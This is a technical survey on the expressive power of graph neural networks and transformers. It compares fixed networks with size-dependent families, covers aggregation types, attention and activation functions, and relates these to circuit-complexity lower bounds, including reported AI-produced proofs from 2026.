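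Sums lose their advantage when the starting numbers can be arbitrarily large. In a star whose centre has the value 0 and whose k leaves all have the value c, a network that uses the mean or the maximum can output c at the centre directly. A sum network receives k·c and can also find k, but to recover c it would have to divide k·c by k, and a ReLU network cannot divide numbers of every size. On these stars its output is always one of finitely many polynomials in k and c, in which c appears only in terms that also contain k. As k grows with c fixed, the output therefore either grows without limit or equals a constant from a finite list that doesn't depend on c. If c is far larger than every constant in the list, the error can be as large as we like for large enough k.

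The same problem occurs on graphs whose vertices all start with the number 1. Suppose a vertex u has k neighbours, each also adjacent to the same c outer vertices. A network that can use both sums and means finds c in two rounds. First, u's neighbours count their own neighbours, and then u averages the counts. With sums alone, u again gets only a multiple of k. The designs also differ on yes-or-no questions, since no fixed network that uses only sums can decide whether a vertex's number is larger than the average of its neighbours' numbers if the numbers can be whole numbers of any size.

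A fixed network that combines sum, mean and maximum still cannot approximate some simple functions, such as the square root of the number of neighbours. This is because, on a star with k identical leaves, its output is a polynomial in k once k is large enough, by the last section's argument about odd numbers of neighbours.

Rosenbluth and his co-authors tested how much of this appears in training. They trained two-layer networks to find c on 10,000 graphs, with k and c between 1 and 100, and tested them with both numbers up to 1,000. On stars, networks with mean aggregation had a relative error below 0.0001 everywhere. At k = 500, sum networks had an error of about 1, which is what always answering 0 would give, even for values of c from the training range. Their error was higher for larger c.

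On the graphs with middle and outer vertices, a network that could use both sums and means had an error of about 0.1 at k = 500. This design has an exact solution, but training didn't find it. To reach it, the first layer has to learn to ignore the means and the second to ignore the sums.

### Messages from one end or from both

A network can compute each message from the sender's state alone (one-sided) or from the states at both ends of the edge (two-sided). Rosenbluth reports that practitioners mostly consider the two-sided design better, and that this matches his own experience. Until recently, most of the theory covered only the one-sided design.

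Grohe and Rosenbluth (2024), in *Are Targeted Messages More Effective?*, prove that one-sided and two-sided messages are equally expressive if the network may grow with its input, even if its size must stay polynomial and its depth bounded. In their proof, one-sided messages correspond to a modal fragment of first-order logic with counting, and two-sided messages to a guarded fragment. The two fragments define the same queries on undirected graphs.

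For one fixed network that sums its messages, the two-sided design is strictly stronger than the one-sided design. Such a network can determine whether a vertex has a neighbour of higher degree (more neighbours) if it is two-sided, but not if it is one-sided. The two-sided network computes every vertex's degree in the first round. In the second round, each neighbour w sends vertex v the message clip(deg w − deg v), which is 1 if w has the larger degree and 0 otherwise. The answer is yes if any message is 1.

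A one-sided network can also answer the query if it is allowed to grow. Each vertex sends a list with one entry for every possible degree, containing a 1 at its own degree and 0 elsewhere. The receiver adds these lists to count its neighbours of each degree, then checks the entries for degrees higher than its own. In a graph with n vertices, the list needs about n entries.

A fixed one-sided network fails on graphs that consist of two groups, with k vertices in the first and l in the second, in which every vertex has edges to the whole other group. A vertex in the first group has l neighbours, and each of those has k, so the correct answer there is yes if k > l. In every round, the network multiplies the state of one group by the size of that group and passes the result to the other. For large groups, its output in the first group is therefore a combination of the terms

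1, l, kl, kl², k²l², …

up to some highest term. The network can't form k − l because k is not on the list, and it can't form l·(k − l) because l² is missing. The highest term dominates when the groups are large, and it has the same sign for k = l − 1 as for k = l + 1. But the answer is no in one case and yes in the other.

The theorem covers sigmoid units as well as ReLUs, but not every activation. According to Rosenbluth, a one-sided network with the square root as its activation can answer the query. He leaves the proof to the reader, but the graphs with two groups make the claim plausible, since √(kl) is larger than l exactly when k is larger than l. A second aggregation also helps, because a network that first sums and then takes maxima can compare a vertex's degree with the largest degree among its neighbours. Rosenbluth notes that sums and means together are also enough. He doesn't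 know whether any query separates the two-sided design from one-sided networks that may use all three aggregations.

If the starting features are 0s and 1s, two-sided messages do not let a fixed network answer any more yes-or-no queries when it uses only the maximum or only the mean. With the maximum, only finitely many states can occur across all graphs. A one-sided network can give each state its own coordinate, so the maximum over the neighbours shows which states occur among them. The receiving node can then compute what each two-sided message would have been. With the mean, there can be infinitely many states, but a finite selection approximates them closely enough. The one-sided network is again much larger, but its size does not depend on the graph.

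### Attention or a virtual node

Message passing moves information only one edge per round, so many designs add a shortcut across the whole graph. One is the global readout from the last section, which practitioners call a *virtual node*. It may average the states instead of adding them. The other is self-attention, used in *graph transformers*, which treat vertices as a transformer treats words. Each vertex gets its own weighted average over all the others, which takes a million scores for 1,000 vertices, whereas a virtual node takes only 1,000 additions.

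Kreuzer and colleagues proved in 2021 that graph transformers can approximate every function of graphs up to a given size. *Distinguished in Uniform* (Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues, 2024) shows that this result owes little to attention, so it is not evidence that attention is far more powerful than message passing. In the 2021 theorem, every vertex has a position encoding that contains its entries in the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that lists the degrees and the edges. The complete set of eigenvalues and eigenvectors is enough to reconstruct the graph, so the encodings already describe the whole input.

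With such encodings, a two-layer feedforward network can do the same. There are finitely many graphs with n vertices, and so finitely many encodings. By the universal approximation theorem, some network outputs nearly the right value for each of them. A graph neural network with a single round works too. Rosenbluth and colleagues describe all these proofs, including the one for graph transformers, as "giant look-up tables". With just ten numbered vertices, there are 2^45 possible graphs, or about 35 trillion.

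A single network for graphs of all sizes can't rely on a lookup table, because a table cannot cover infinitely many graphs. The usual encodings are also much less powerful here, because they don't identify a graph when its size is unlimited. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove three results about single networks, comparing those with a virtual node to GPS, a graph transformer that runs message passing and self-attention side by side in every layer.

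Neither design can decide whether a graph is 3-colourable, meaning that its vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour, unless P = NP. This problem is NP-complete, and a fixed network runs in polynomial time. If a program can evaluate the network and compute the position encodings in polynomial time, a network that solved the problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Arbitrary real weights can encode advice, so for networks with such weights the argument would only show that NP is contained in P/poly, which is also unlikely given the Karp–Lipton theorem.

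GPS cannot compute n², where n is the number of vertices. Its attention takes averages, and an average is never larger than the largest value that goes into it. On graphs without edges, every number inside the network therefore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on n, even with position encodings, as long as those are bounded. The final readout may add up the states of all n vertices, but the total is at most a constant times n, which is less than n² once n exceeds the constant. A network with a virtual node can compute n² by adding up a 1 from each vertex, sending the total n to every vertex, and then adding up these n copies of n.

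The third result goes the other way. Take a graph without edges that has l vertices with the features (2, 1) and r·l vertices with the features (2, 2). One attention head can score the second kind higher than the first, by 9 from the point of view of the first kind and by 12 from that of the second. If it then averages the value 3 for the first kind and 2 for the second, the vertices of the first kind get

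(3 + 2r·e^9) / (1 + r·e^9) = 2 + 1/(1 + r·e^9),

and those of the second kind get the same expression with e^12. The target function is the sum of these outputs over all vertices. GPS computes it exactly. A network with a virtual node can produce only formulas in l and r with powers of 1 + r in the denominator, because that is what averaging over all l·(1 + r) vertices yields. Such a formula can match the target for at most finitely many r. For any larger r, the error grows without limit as l increases.

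Growth removes both limitations. A GPS network can add up a 1 from each vertex in its final readout and then square the total n with a feedforward network that folds it, much as the small parity network did. Let z = n/2^m, and let fold(z) be 2z up to z = 1/2 and 2 − 2z above. Then

z² = z − fold(z)/4 − fold(fold(z))/16 − …,

and m folds give the exact result for every whole number n up to 2^m. For n = 3 and m = 2, the folds turn 3/4 into 1/2 and then into 1, and 3/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 = 9/16 = z². Ten folds are enough for all graphs of up to 1,024 vertices. In the other direction, Rosenbluth and colleagues cite a proof by Cai and colleagues that about n layers with a virtual node can imitate a layer of self-attention, under strong assumptions on the features. A constant number of layers is also enough if their width is a power of n.

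### What training found

To test the result on |V|², Rosenbluth and colleagues trained both designs on 100,000 random graphs with 10 to 50 vertices and evaluated them on graphs with up to 200. The networks had three layers and a width of 256, and GPS also received the eigenvector encodings. The network with a virtual node predicted |V|² perfectly at every size. GPS had a low error up to 50 vertices, but its error rose rapidly beyond that.

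For the attention-weighted sum, they trained on another 100,000 graphs, with l up to 10 and r up to 5, and tested with both up to 50. The errors of both designs grew roughly in proportion to l and r, about twice as fast with a virtual node as with GPS. Rosenbluth and colleagues read this as agreeing with their theorem, but the target is a poor test of it. Since (3 + 2x)/(1 + x) is 2 + 1/(1 + x), the target equals

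2·|V| + l/(1 + r·e^9) + r·l/(1 + r·e^12),

and the last two terms together stay below 0.007 over the whole test range. A network with a virtual node could therefore have been almost perfect by doubling the number of vertices. With r = 1, the two terms reach 1 only at about 7,700 vertices of each kind. The difference between the designs in this experiment must come from training, because the limit on expressivity hardly matters at these sizes.

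They also compared the designs on six standard datasets. The table gives each kind of network's best score. Higher is better except in the fourth row, which measures error.

| Dataset | Message passing only | With a virtual node | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PascalVOC-SP (objects in images) | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.444 |
| COCO-SP (objects in images) | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.388 |
| Peptides-func (function of peptides) | 0.686 | 0.682 | 0.653 |
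| Peptides-struct (structure of peptides, error) | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| ogbg-code2 (names of Python methods) | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.195 |
| ogbg-molpcba (activity of molecules) | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.304 |

Neither design performs better overall, and plain message passing does best on the peptide tasks. Rosenbluth and colleagues say that these results are only loosely related to their theorems. An advantage on a benchmark can have many causes, and none of the six tasks requires computing anything like |V|².

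### ReLU against sigmoid and tanh

Barceló and colleagues proved that for any query in the logic GC2, a single ReLU network can answer it on all graphs. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto prove that this isn't true of networks that use the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) or the hyperbolic tangent tanh(z), which are smooth activations that level off on both sides. Their result disproves a conjecture that the sigmoid could do as much as the ReLU.

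The counterexample is the query "every neighbour has degree at least 2". A ReLU network answers it in two rounds. Each vertex computes the flag relu(2 − degree), which is 1 if it has only one neighbour and 0 if it has more. A vertex satisfies the query if its neighbours' flags sum to 0.

The counterexample for tanh is a pair of trees that differ by one vertex. In both trees, the root has m children, and all of them except the first have k children of their own. The first child has no children in one tree and one child in the other, so its degree is 1 or 2. The correct answer at the root is no for the first tree and yes for the second. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto show that for any fixed tanh network, the outputs at the two roots come arbitrarily close to each other as k and m increase.

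The root must detect one unusual child among m. If each ordinary child sends 0.1 and m is about 100, the sum is about 10, and the unusual child can change it by at most 1. But tanh(10) and tanh(11) differ by less than four billionths. A bias of −10 would shift the sum back to where tanh is steep, but only for this value of m.

The network could avoid the problem if the ordinary children sent exactly 0, as the ReLU flags do, since relu(1 − k) is 1 at k = 0 and 0 for every k from 1 upwards. But the functions that a tanh network computes are *Pfaffian*, meaning they satisfy a certain chain of polynomial differential equations, and a non-constant Pfaffian function of one variable has only finitely many zeros. If the ordinary children's message is exactly 0 for all large k, it must therefore be 0 for every k, and then the unusual child sends nothing useful either. If the message only gets close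 to 0 as k grows, enough children still add up to a sum at which tanh is flat.

The proof also needs tanh to approach its limit faster than 1/m^j for every j. The root adds up m messages, each with a small error, and the total error must still vanish as m grows. For tanh and the sigmoid, each error shrinks exponentially, so the sum of m errors still goes to zero.

### A repair that hardly grows

A tanh network can answer the same queries if its size can grow very slowly with the largest degree Δ. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto use four tanh units to build a step-like function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 and is flat at both points. Applying it to a value near 0 or 1 brings the value much closer to that point, because the new error is proportional to the square of the old one. Starting from an error of 0.2, their bounds on the error after one to four applications are 0.1, 0.025, 0.0016 and 0.000006.

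A vertex with Δ neighbours may add up Δ such errors, so each must be below about 1/(2Δ) for the sum to round to the right whole number. For Δ = 1,000 this takes four applications, and for Δ = 1,000,000 it takes five. For a GC2 query of depth d, which counts how many logical operations are nested in it, the largest network that the vertices use to combine messages has size at most

(9 + 4·log₂(2 + log₂(Δ + 2)))·d.

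For the query about neighbours of degree at least 2, which has depth 4, the bound is about 93 for degrees up to a thousand and about 107 for degrees up to a million. A ReLU network of size at most 16 is enough for all graphs. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto call this slow growth in the bound "almost-uniform expressivity". The description is fair, and the construction is closer to a single network than the formula implies, because all the added layers are copies of the same step-like function with the same weights, and only the number of copies depends on Δ.

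The first experiment ran networks with hand-set weights on the two trees. It used the query above and a second query of depth 7: whether a red vertex has a neighbour with both a red and a blue neighbour. The ReLU network kept the outputs at the two roots exactly 1 apart at every size. The smooth network had trouble separating them in trees of more than 1,500 vertices if it applied its step-like function eight times or fewer. With ten applications for the first query and twelve for the second, the difference stayed close to 1 in trees of up to 4,000 vertices.

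However, the smooth network used arctan rather than tanh or the sigmoid, and the impossibility theorem as stated does not seem to cover arctan. Arctan approaches its limit only about as fast as 1/z, so the sum of m such errors at the root need not vanish. The experiment shows one arctan network losing the signal as the trees grow, but it does not settle whether a better fixed arctan network could keep it. The repair also has to be applied more times with arctan, because each application shrinks the error only by a constant factor. The corresponding bound is (10 + 3.5·log₂(Δ + 2))·d, or about 180 and 319 where tanh needs 93 and 107. The formula printed with the experiment looks like a misprint, because applying it repeatedly would drive every value to 1/2. The version in the appendix, 1/2 + (2/π)·arctan(2z − 1), has the required properties.

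In the second experiment, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto trained sigmoid and clipped-ReLU networks on the same two queries instead of setting the weights by hand. They used 3,750 random graphs of 50 to 2,000 vertices for training and 1,250 more for testing. The errors were similar, though slightly lower for the sigmoid networks. So clipped-ReLU networks, which can in principle be right on every graph, were no easier to train. But the test graphs had the same range of sizes as the training graphs, and an average degree of only 5. The theorem predicts that sigmoid networks will have trouble at vertices with very many neighbours, and random graphs like these contain hardly any.

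### Is uniform expressivity too strict?

Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto conclude that uniform expressivity is desirable but should be used alongside other measures. Sigmoid networks can't express a simple query uniformly, yet in practice, going from a thousand neighbours to a million takes one more repetition of a small function. They add that people often don't know the structure of the query they want a network to learn, so they couldn't use uniform expressivity to choose the network's design.

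Rosenbluth considers the uniform notion more meaningful, for practice as well as theory. He argues that networks without a size limit are too large to build, and that networks of polynomial size work only on graphs no larger than those in training. He says both the theory and his experiments show that on larger graphs "they fail miserably".

The constructions above help compare the two positions because they show how much growth is enough in each case, though smaller networks may also work.

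| Design | Task that no fixed network of this design can do | Growth that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh or sigmoid units | Check that every neighbour has degree at least 2 | log log Δ |
| Attention (GPS) | Compute the square of the number of vertices | log n |
| One-sided messages, sum | Find a neighbour of larger degree | n |
| Sum aggregation | Find the value c that all neighbours share, for c up to M | M |
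| Attention or virtual node | Decide 3-colourability | probably more than any polynomial |

The entry for sum aggregation comes from dividing all values by M and then using the construction for values between 0 and 1 with an error M times smaller.

The uniform standard classes all five rows as impossible, although the first needs almost no growth in the network and the last is probably infeasible. This supports Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto's argument. Someone who knows that no vertex will have more than a million neighbours loses little by choosing tanh, which can't be learned from an impossibility result alone.

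The second row supports Rosenbluth. A GPS network needs only ten folds to compute |V|² for every graph of up to 1,024 vertices, and eight are enough for the 200 vertices of the test. Yet the GPS network trained on graphs of up to 50 vertices failed well before 200. Training penalized errors only on those small graphs, so it did not help that a slightly bigger network exists that is correct on larger ones.

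If engineers can rebuild or retrain the network whenever the graphs get larger, they need to know how fast it must grow, and uniform expressivity alone is too coarse to show this. If they train a network once on small graphs and then use it on large ones, the network cannot grow. A proof that no fixed network of that design can do the task then shows that the network must fail at some size, but not at which size the errors begin. For the attention-weighted sum, that size can be in the thousands.

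## When does an impossibility proof for one notion hold for the other?

A proof that no family of networks solves a problem also rules out every fixed network, since a fixed network is a family that uses the same network for every input size. But a proof that no fixed network solves a problem may not rule out families. For example, no fixed tanh network can check that all of a vertex's neighbours have degree at least 2, but a family whose networks grow very slowly with the input can.

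The two kinds of proof differ in what the failing input size may depend on:

- Against fixed networks: for every network N, there is a size n at which N gets some input wrong.
- Against families of size s(n): there is a size n at which every network of size at most s(n) gets some input wrong.

In the first case, a bigger network may fail only at a larger n, so every n may have a network that handles it even though no single network handles them all. In the second, no network within the limit works at that n, so the proof often gives a minimum size for a network that handles inputs of size n.

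An impossibility proof for network families applies to a fixed network only if that network meets the proof's conditions on precision, weights and running time. Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network stores a circuit family in one real weight, so a bound on families whose weights have log n bits doesn't apply to it. A bound on constant-depth families doesn't apply to the two-unit recurrent network for parity either, because that network unrolls into n layers on an input of length n. A proof that relies on a rule for constructing the family's networks may not apply to a fixed transformer whose position encodings contain advice.

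### Parity, one input length at a time

The theorem that parity is not in AC0 covers arbitrary circuit families, uniform or not. For circuits of depth 2 the proof is short. Suppose an OR of several ANDs computes parity, and one of the ANDs does not depend on the bit x_5. If that AND outputs 1 on some string, it still outputs 1 after x_5 flips. One of the two strings has an even number of 1s, so the circuit is wrong on it. Every AND that can output 1 must therefore read all n bits, so it accepts only one string. There are 2^(n−1) strings with an odd number of 1s, so the circuit needs at least that many ANDs, or 524,288 for n = 20.

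For deeper circuits, the usual proof fixes most of the input bits at random. If each bit becomes 0 with probability 45%, becomes 1 with probability 45% and otherwise stays free, then an AND of 20 bits receives no 0 with probability 0.55^20, about six in a million. Large gates therefore almost always become constant, while small gates already depend on few bits. Johan Håstad's switching lemma of 1986 shows that, after such a step, small ORs of ANDs can usually be rewritten as small ANDs of ORs, so two neighbouring levels of the circuit can merge. Repeating the step reduces the circuit to depth 2, but it must still compute parity, or its opposite, on the remaining free bits. A depth-d circuit for parity therefore needs size at least about 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))), where c > 0 depends only on d.

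The proof that AC0 circuits can't compute parity applies to an arbitrary circuit at a single input length n, so it holds however the circuit was found. Hao, Angluin and Frank showed that hard-attention transformers can be converted into AC0 circuits, whatever their position encodings. So no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length, even with new weights for each length.

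### A communication argument against one layer

Another way to rule out entire families is to count how much information can pass through a layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) did this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to find the earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it.

A simple version has k stored bits, each with a slot in front of it. One slot contains a star, the others contain a dot, and the input ends with another star. If the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the star marks the third, the input is

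· 1 · 0 ★ 1 · 1 ★

and the correct output is 1. If the star marks the second bit, the correct output is 0.

Imagine that Alice knows the bits and Bob knows where the star is. Both know the network, which has one layer with h attention heads. Each head computes a weighted average of vectors of m numbers, and p bits are enough for each number, including sums. They can run the network together as follows:

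1. The last token is always a star at position 2k + 1, so Alice can compute the attention scores of her own tokens. For each head, she adds up her terms of the numerator, e^(score_j)·Vx_j, and of the denominator, e^(score_j). She sends Bob these m + 1 numbers per head.
2. Bob adds the terms for the slots, divides, and applies the feedforward network at the last position. The output is the bit he wanted.

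Alice's message doesn't depend on the position of the star. Bob could therefore reuse the same message with the star in every slot in turn and read off all k bits. So the message must differ for each of the 2^k possible strings, which requires

h·(m + 1)·p ≥ k.

With 12 heads, vectors of 64 numbers and 16-bit precision, the left side is 12,480. So every layer of this kind fails on some input with 12,481 stored bits (24,963 tokens), whatever its weights, position encodings or feedforward network. For a million stored bits, a layer with the same head size and precision needs at least 962 heads.

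The bound does not hold for two layers. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it, and in the second, the last position attends to the position where the copied token is a star. A constant number of heads and about log n bits are enough. The communication argument fails because, after the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions contain information about Bob's star.

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the method to multi-layer transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Their task is to apply L functions in a row, each given in the input as a table. They prove that, for any fixed L, L layers are not enough unless the width or the precision grows like some power of n. With L + 1 layers, the width and precision needed are exponentially smaller.

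Arguments of this type also cannot show that width times precision must exceed about n, because at that point Alice can send her entire input. The tasks can be easy for circuits. For example, the star task is in AC0, because a circuit can find the marked bit with one AND per slot and a single OR.

### Allender's theorem needs the building rule

Each way to choose n entries of an n×n matrix, one from each row and column, gives a product, and the *permanent* is the sum of these products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) computes both for the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. Determinants are easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that permanents are as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, even if every entry is 0 or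 1.

Eric Allender proved in *The Permanent Requires Large Uniform Threshold Circuits* (1999) that the permanent is not in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. The proof uses questions about whether a polynomial-time check succeeds for most strings.

1. Suppose uniform TC0 circuits do compute the permanent. Counting solutions is then easy, so uniform TC0 contains all "most" questions, and they are also in P.
2. Now nest the questions: "for most y, does the check succeed for most z?" By step 1, a polynomial-time program can answer the inner question, so the whole is a single "most" question again. The same goes for any fixed number of nested questions.
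3. All of P is therefore in uniform TC0. P contains a hardest problem, to which very simple circuits reduce all the others. The depth that this problem needs, plus a constant, is enough for everything in P, including the nested questions. Call this depth d.
4. Each uniform family of depth d comes from a program that answers questions about single wires. Let D be the following problem. Given such a program, padded to a suitable length, evaluate the circuit it describes on this same input and give the opposite answer. A threshold gate asks whether enough of its inputs are 1, so evaluating d levels takes a fixed number of nested "most" questions. By steps 2 and 3, some program p describes depth-d circuits for D. When the input is p itself, its circuit would have to output the opposite of its own output.

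This is the same diagonal argument Turing used for the halting problem. It depends on the building rule in step 4, where a program for the whole family serves as an input. An arbitrary family has no such program. The input can't contain the circuit itself either, because a circuit with n² wires takes more than n² bits to describe and the input has only n.

The theorem still covers a single pass of a fixed transformer with about log n bits of precision and easily computed position encodings, since that computation stays within DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. No such transformer can compute the permanent for matrices of every size, and this doesn't depend on any conjecture. No one knows whether a family with freely chosen weights could do so.

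### Williams's way around the rule

Ryan Williams proved in 2010 that even non-uniform families of ACC0 circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP. ACC0 extends AC0 with gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by some fixed number. NEXP is the class of problems whose yes answers have exponentially long proofs that a program can check in exponential time.

Williams also used diagonalisation, but applied it to programs instead of circuits. He first found an algorithm that decides whether an ACC0 circuit ever outputs 1, somewhat faster than trying all 2^n inputs. Suppose that NEXP had polynomial-size ACC0 circuits. Earlier results show that the exponentially long proofs could then be chosen so that a small circuit outputs any requested bit. A program could guess this small circuit instead of the full proof, build an ACC0 circuit that outputs 1 wherever the proof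 contains an error, and use the fast algorithm to check for errors. It would then take noticeably fewer than 2^n steps to solve problems that, by a diagonal argument over programs, need about 2^n steps even with guessing. The circuits need no building rule because the program guesses only the circuit for the current input length.

A similarly fast algorithm for TC0 circuits would separate NEXP from non-uniform TC0. The method used for parity probably can't do this, because it relies on a property that separates simple functions from random ones and is easy to check from a table of all the function's values. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that a property like this for TC0 would also distinguish pseudorandom functions computed by TC0 circuits from random ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, TC0 circuits can compute pseudorandom functions that can't be distinguished this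 way.

AI systems settled many old problems in this area in the autumn of 2026, but apparently did not separate TC0 from NC1 or NEXP. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from an OpenAI model, and none of the titles describes such a separation. The quantum section does include a proof that parity is not in QAC0, the quantum counterpart of AC0. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, points out that a proof of NEXP ⊄ P/poly was also missing, "surely not for lack of trying". Because P/poly contains TC0, that result would be stronger than separating NEXP from TC0, so its absence alone wouldn't show that the TC0 question is open.

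| Statement | With a building rule | For arbitrary families |
|---|---|---|
| Parity is not in AC0 | proved | proved |
| Some NEXP problem is not in ACC0 | proved | proved |
| Some NEXP problem is not in TC0 | proved | apparently open |
| The permanent is not in TC0 | proved (DLOGTIME) | apparently open |
| Some NC1 problem is not in TC0 | apparently open | apparently open |

The third row is easy to prove with a building rule, because uniform TC0 lies inside P and exponential time is known to be enough to solve more problems than polynomial time. Without a rule, a proof of the fourth row would also prove the third, since exponential time is enough to compute a permanent.

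For Boolean circuits with no limit on depth, the known lower bounds are very weak. Williams and Or Zamir noticed that an OpenAI paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication implies that deciding whether all words in a list are different takes circuits of more than linear size. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind were all linear. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), deciding this for a list of N bits in total needs on the order of N·(log N)^η gates, for some unknown η > 0. The bound holds for arbitrary circuit families, but it excludes only circuits of almost linear size. Comparing every pair of words takes at most 4N² gates.

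### What VP ≠ VNP rules out

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a much larger bound for *arithmetic circuits*, which build polynomials from variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials that such circuits compute in polynomial size, if the number of variables and the degree are also polynomial in n. VNP contains the sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is among the hardest of them. VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size.

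Anthropic's proof shows that the n×n permanent requires size at least 2^(c·(log₂ n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the exponent in OpenAI's proof is 5/4 instead of 4/3, and that the best known circuits have size about 2^n. Since n^k is 2^(k·log₂ n), the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but n may have to be very large. If c were 1, the bound would pass n² at n = 256 and n^10 only at n = 2^1000.

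This bound applies to arbitrary families of circuits, which may use any constants. According to Aaronson, both proofs nevertheless end in a diagonalisation, so a diagonal argument does not always need a rule for building the circuits. Allender's argument needs one because his problem D takes the program that builds the family as input.

The theorem does not limit threshold circuits. An arithmetic circuit for the permanent has to produce the right polynomial, whereas a Boolean circuit only has to give the right value when the inputs are bits. For example, x² and x are different polynomials but agree on 0 and 1. Threshold gates can also compare numbers and extract their digits, which may allow shortcuts that addition and multiplication do not.

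In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the Boolean counterpart as the statement that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth about (log n)² cannot count the solutions to NP problems, even if no building rule is required. That would put the permanent outside non-uniform TC0, because threshold circuits of constant depth convert to ordinary circuits of depth about log n. But VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply the Boolean statement, since arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. As an example, Fortnow notes that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a depth-2 Boolean circuit outputs 1 on any input, while a few random evaluations can show whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes a non-zero polynomial.

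For neural networks, the theorem therefore applies directly only if every operation is an addition or a multiplication. This leaves out networks with ReLUs, threshold gates or softmax.

### Which claims about transformers are unconditional?

The table sorts some common claims by what their proofs need. "Single pass" means a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision.

| Transformers cannot … | Status | Can a family escape? |
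|---|---|---|
| compute parity with hard attention and a fixed number of layers | unconditional | no |
| solve the star task with one layer | unconditional | only if width times precision grows like n |
| apply L functions in a row with L layers, attending only backwards | unconditional | only if width or precision grows like a power of n |
| compute the permanent in a single pass | unconditional for a fixed transformer | unknown |
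| track permutations of five objects in a single pass | conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1 | not if the non-uniform classes differ |
| decide directed graph connectivity in a single pass | conditional on TC0 ≠ NL | not if the non-uniform classes differ |
| solve 3SAT with a polynomial chain of thought | conditional on P ≠ NP | not if NP ⊄ P/poly |
| compute parity with softmax and a constant margin between yes and no | only for fixed weights and no chain of thought | yes, with larger weights |
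| decide at constant precision whether a string has more 1s than 0s | only for fixed precision and no chain of thought | yes, with about log n bits |

The softmax claim goes back to a 2020 paper by Michael Hahn, which showed that changing one of n symbols changes the output by at most about C/n, a bound similar to the later one by Qiao and colleagues. The constant C depends on the weights, which can grow with n in a family of networks. Even a fixed network can give the right answer, with a gap between its outputs for different answers that shrinks as n grows. Chiang and Cholak constructed such a network for parity in 2022 and showed that layer normalisation can restore the gap. Hahn's bound doesn't cover the normalised version, because layer normalisation can magnify small differences without limit.

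A conditional claim about a fixed transformer needs only the assumption that the uniform classes differ, while one about arbitrary families needs the stronger assumption that the non-uniform classes differ. The 3SAT claim likewise needs P ≠ NP for one transformer and NP ⊄ P/poly for a family. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Aaronson puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% before the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

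He had lowered it from 97% in October, when AI systems refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some δ > 0, but an OpenAI model found an algorithm that takes roughly e^(n/√(log n)). Some claims about language models relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is now also false. In 2024, for example, Alman and Yu argued that models that run in substantially less than n² time cannot do certain document-comparison tasks that transformers can. They assumed either the strong exponential time hypothesis or a weaker conjecture about finding orthogonal vectors, so their conclusion now depends on the second alone.

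## Does a solution for all sizes mean a trained network will handle larger inputs?

No, a proof of uniform expressivity shows only that some choice of weights is correct at every size. Training on small inputs may produce other weights that are correct only on small inputs. Researchers have found conditions under which an idealised form of training reaches a solution for all sizes, and for transformers these conditions predict experimental results well.

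### Existence, learning and size generalisation

People easily run together three claims about a network design and a task:

- **Existence:** some network of this design is correct on inputs of every size.
- **Learning:** training on small inputs finds such a network.
- **Size generalisation:** the trained network stays correct on inputs larger than any in its training data.

A trained network can be correct at every input size only if such a network exists, but its existence doesn't guarantee that training will find it or that a network trained on short inputs will handle longer ones. Suppose a network is trained to compute parity on strings of at most 50 bits. A function that computes parity at every length fits this data exactly as well as one that computes parity up to 50 bits and returns 0 for anything longer, so more strings of at most 50 bits cannot distinguish them. Whether the trained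 network handles longer strings depends on which of the many networks that fit the data the training procedure tends to reach.

A network can also generalise over a limited range without being correct at every size. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, describe a 2021 study of addition by Nogueira and colleagues. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit numbers. After training on 30-digit numbers, models could generalise to 60 digits.

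### A sequence of transformers and its limit

Many transformers learn a separate position encoding for each position, so a longer context window means more parameters. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore study a sequence of transformers T_1, T_2, T_3, ..., where T_n has a context window of length n. An idealised learner picks each T_n so that it matches the target function on all inputs of length up to n/2. They ask whether T_n is then also correct on inputs of length n/2 to n.

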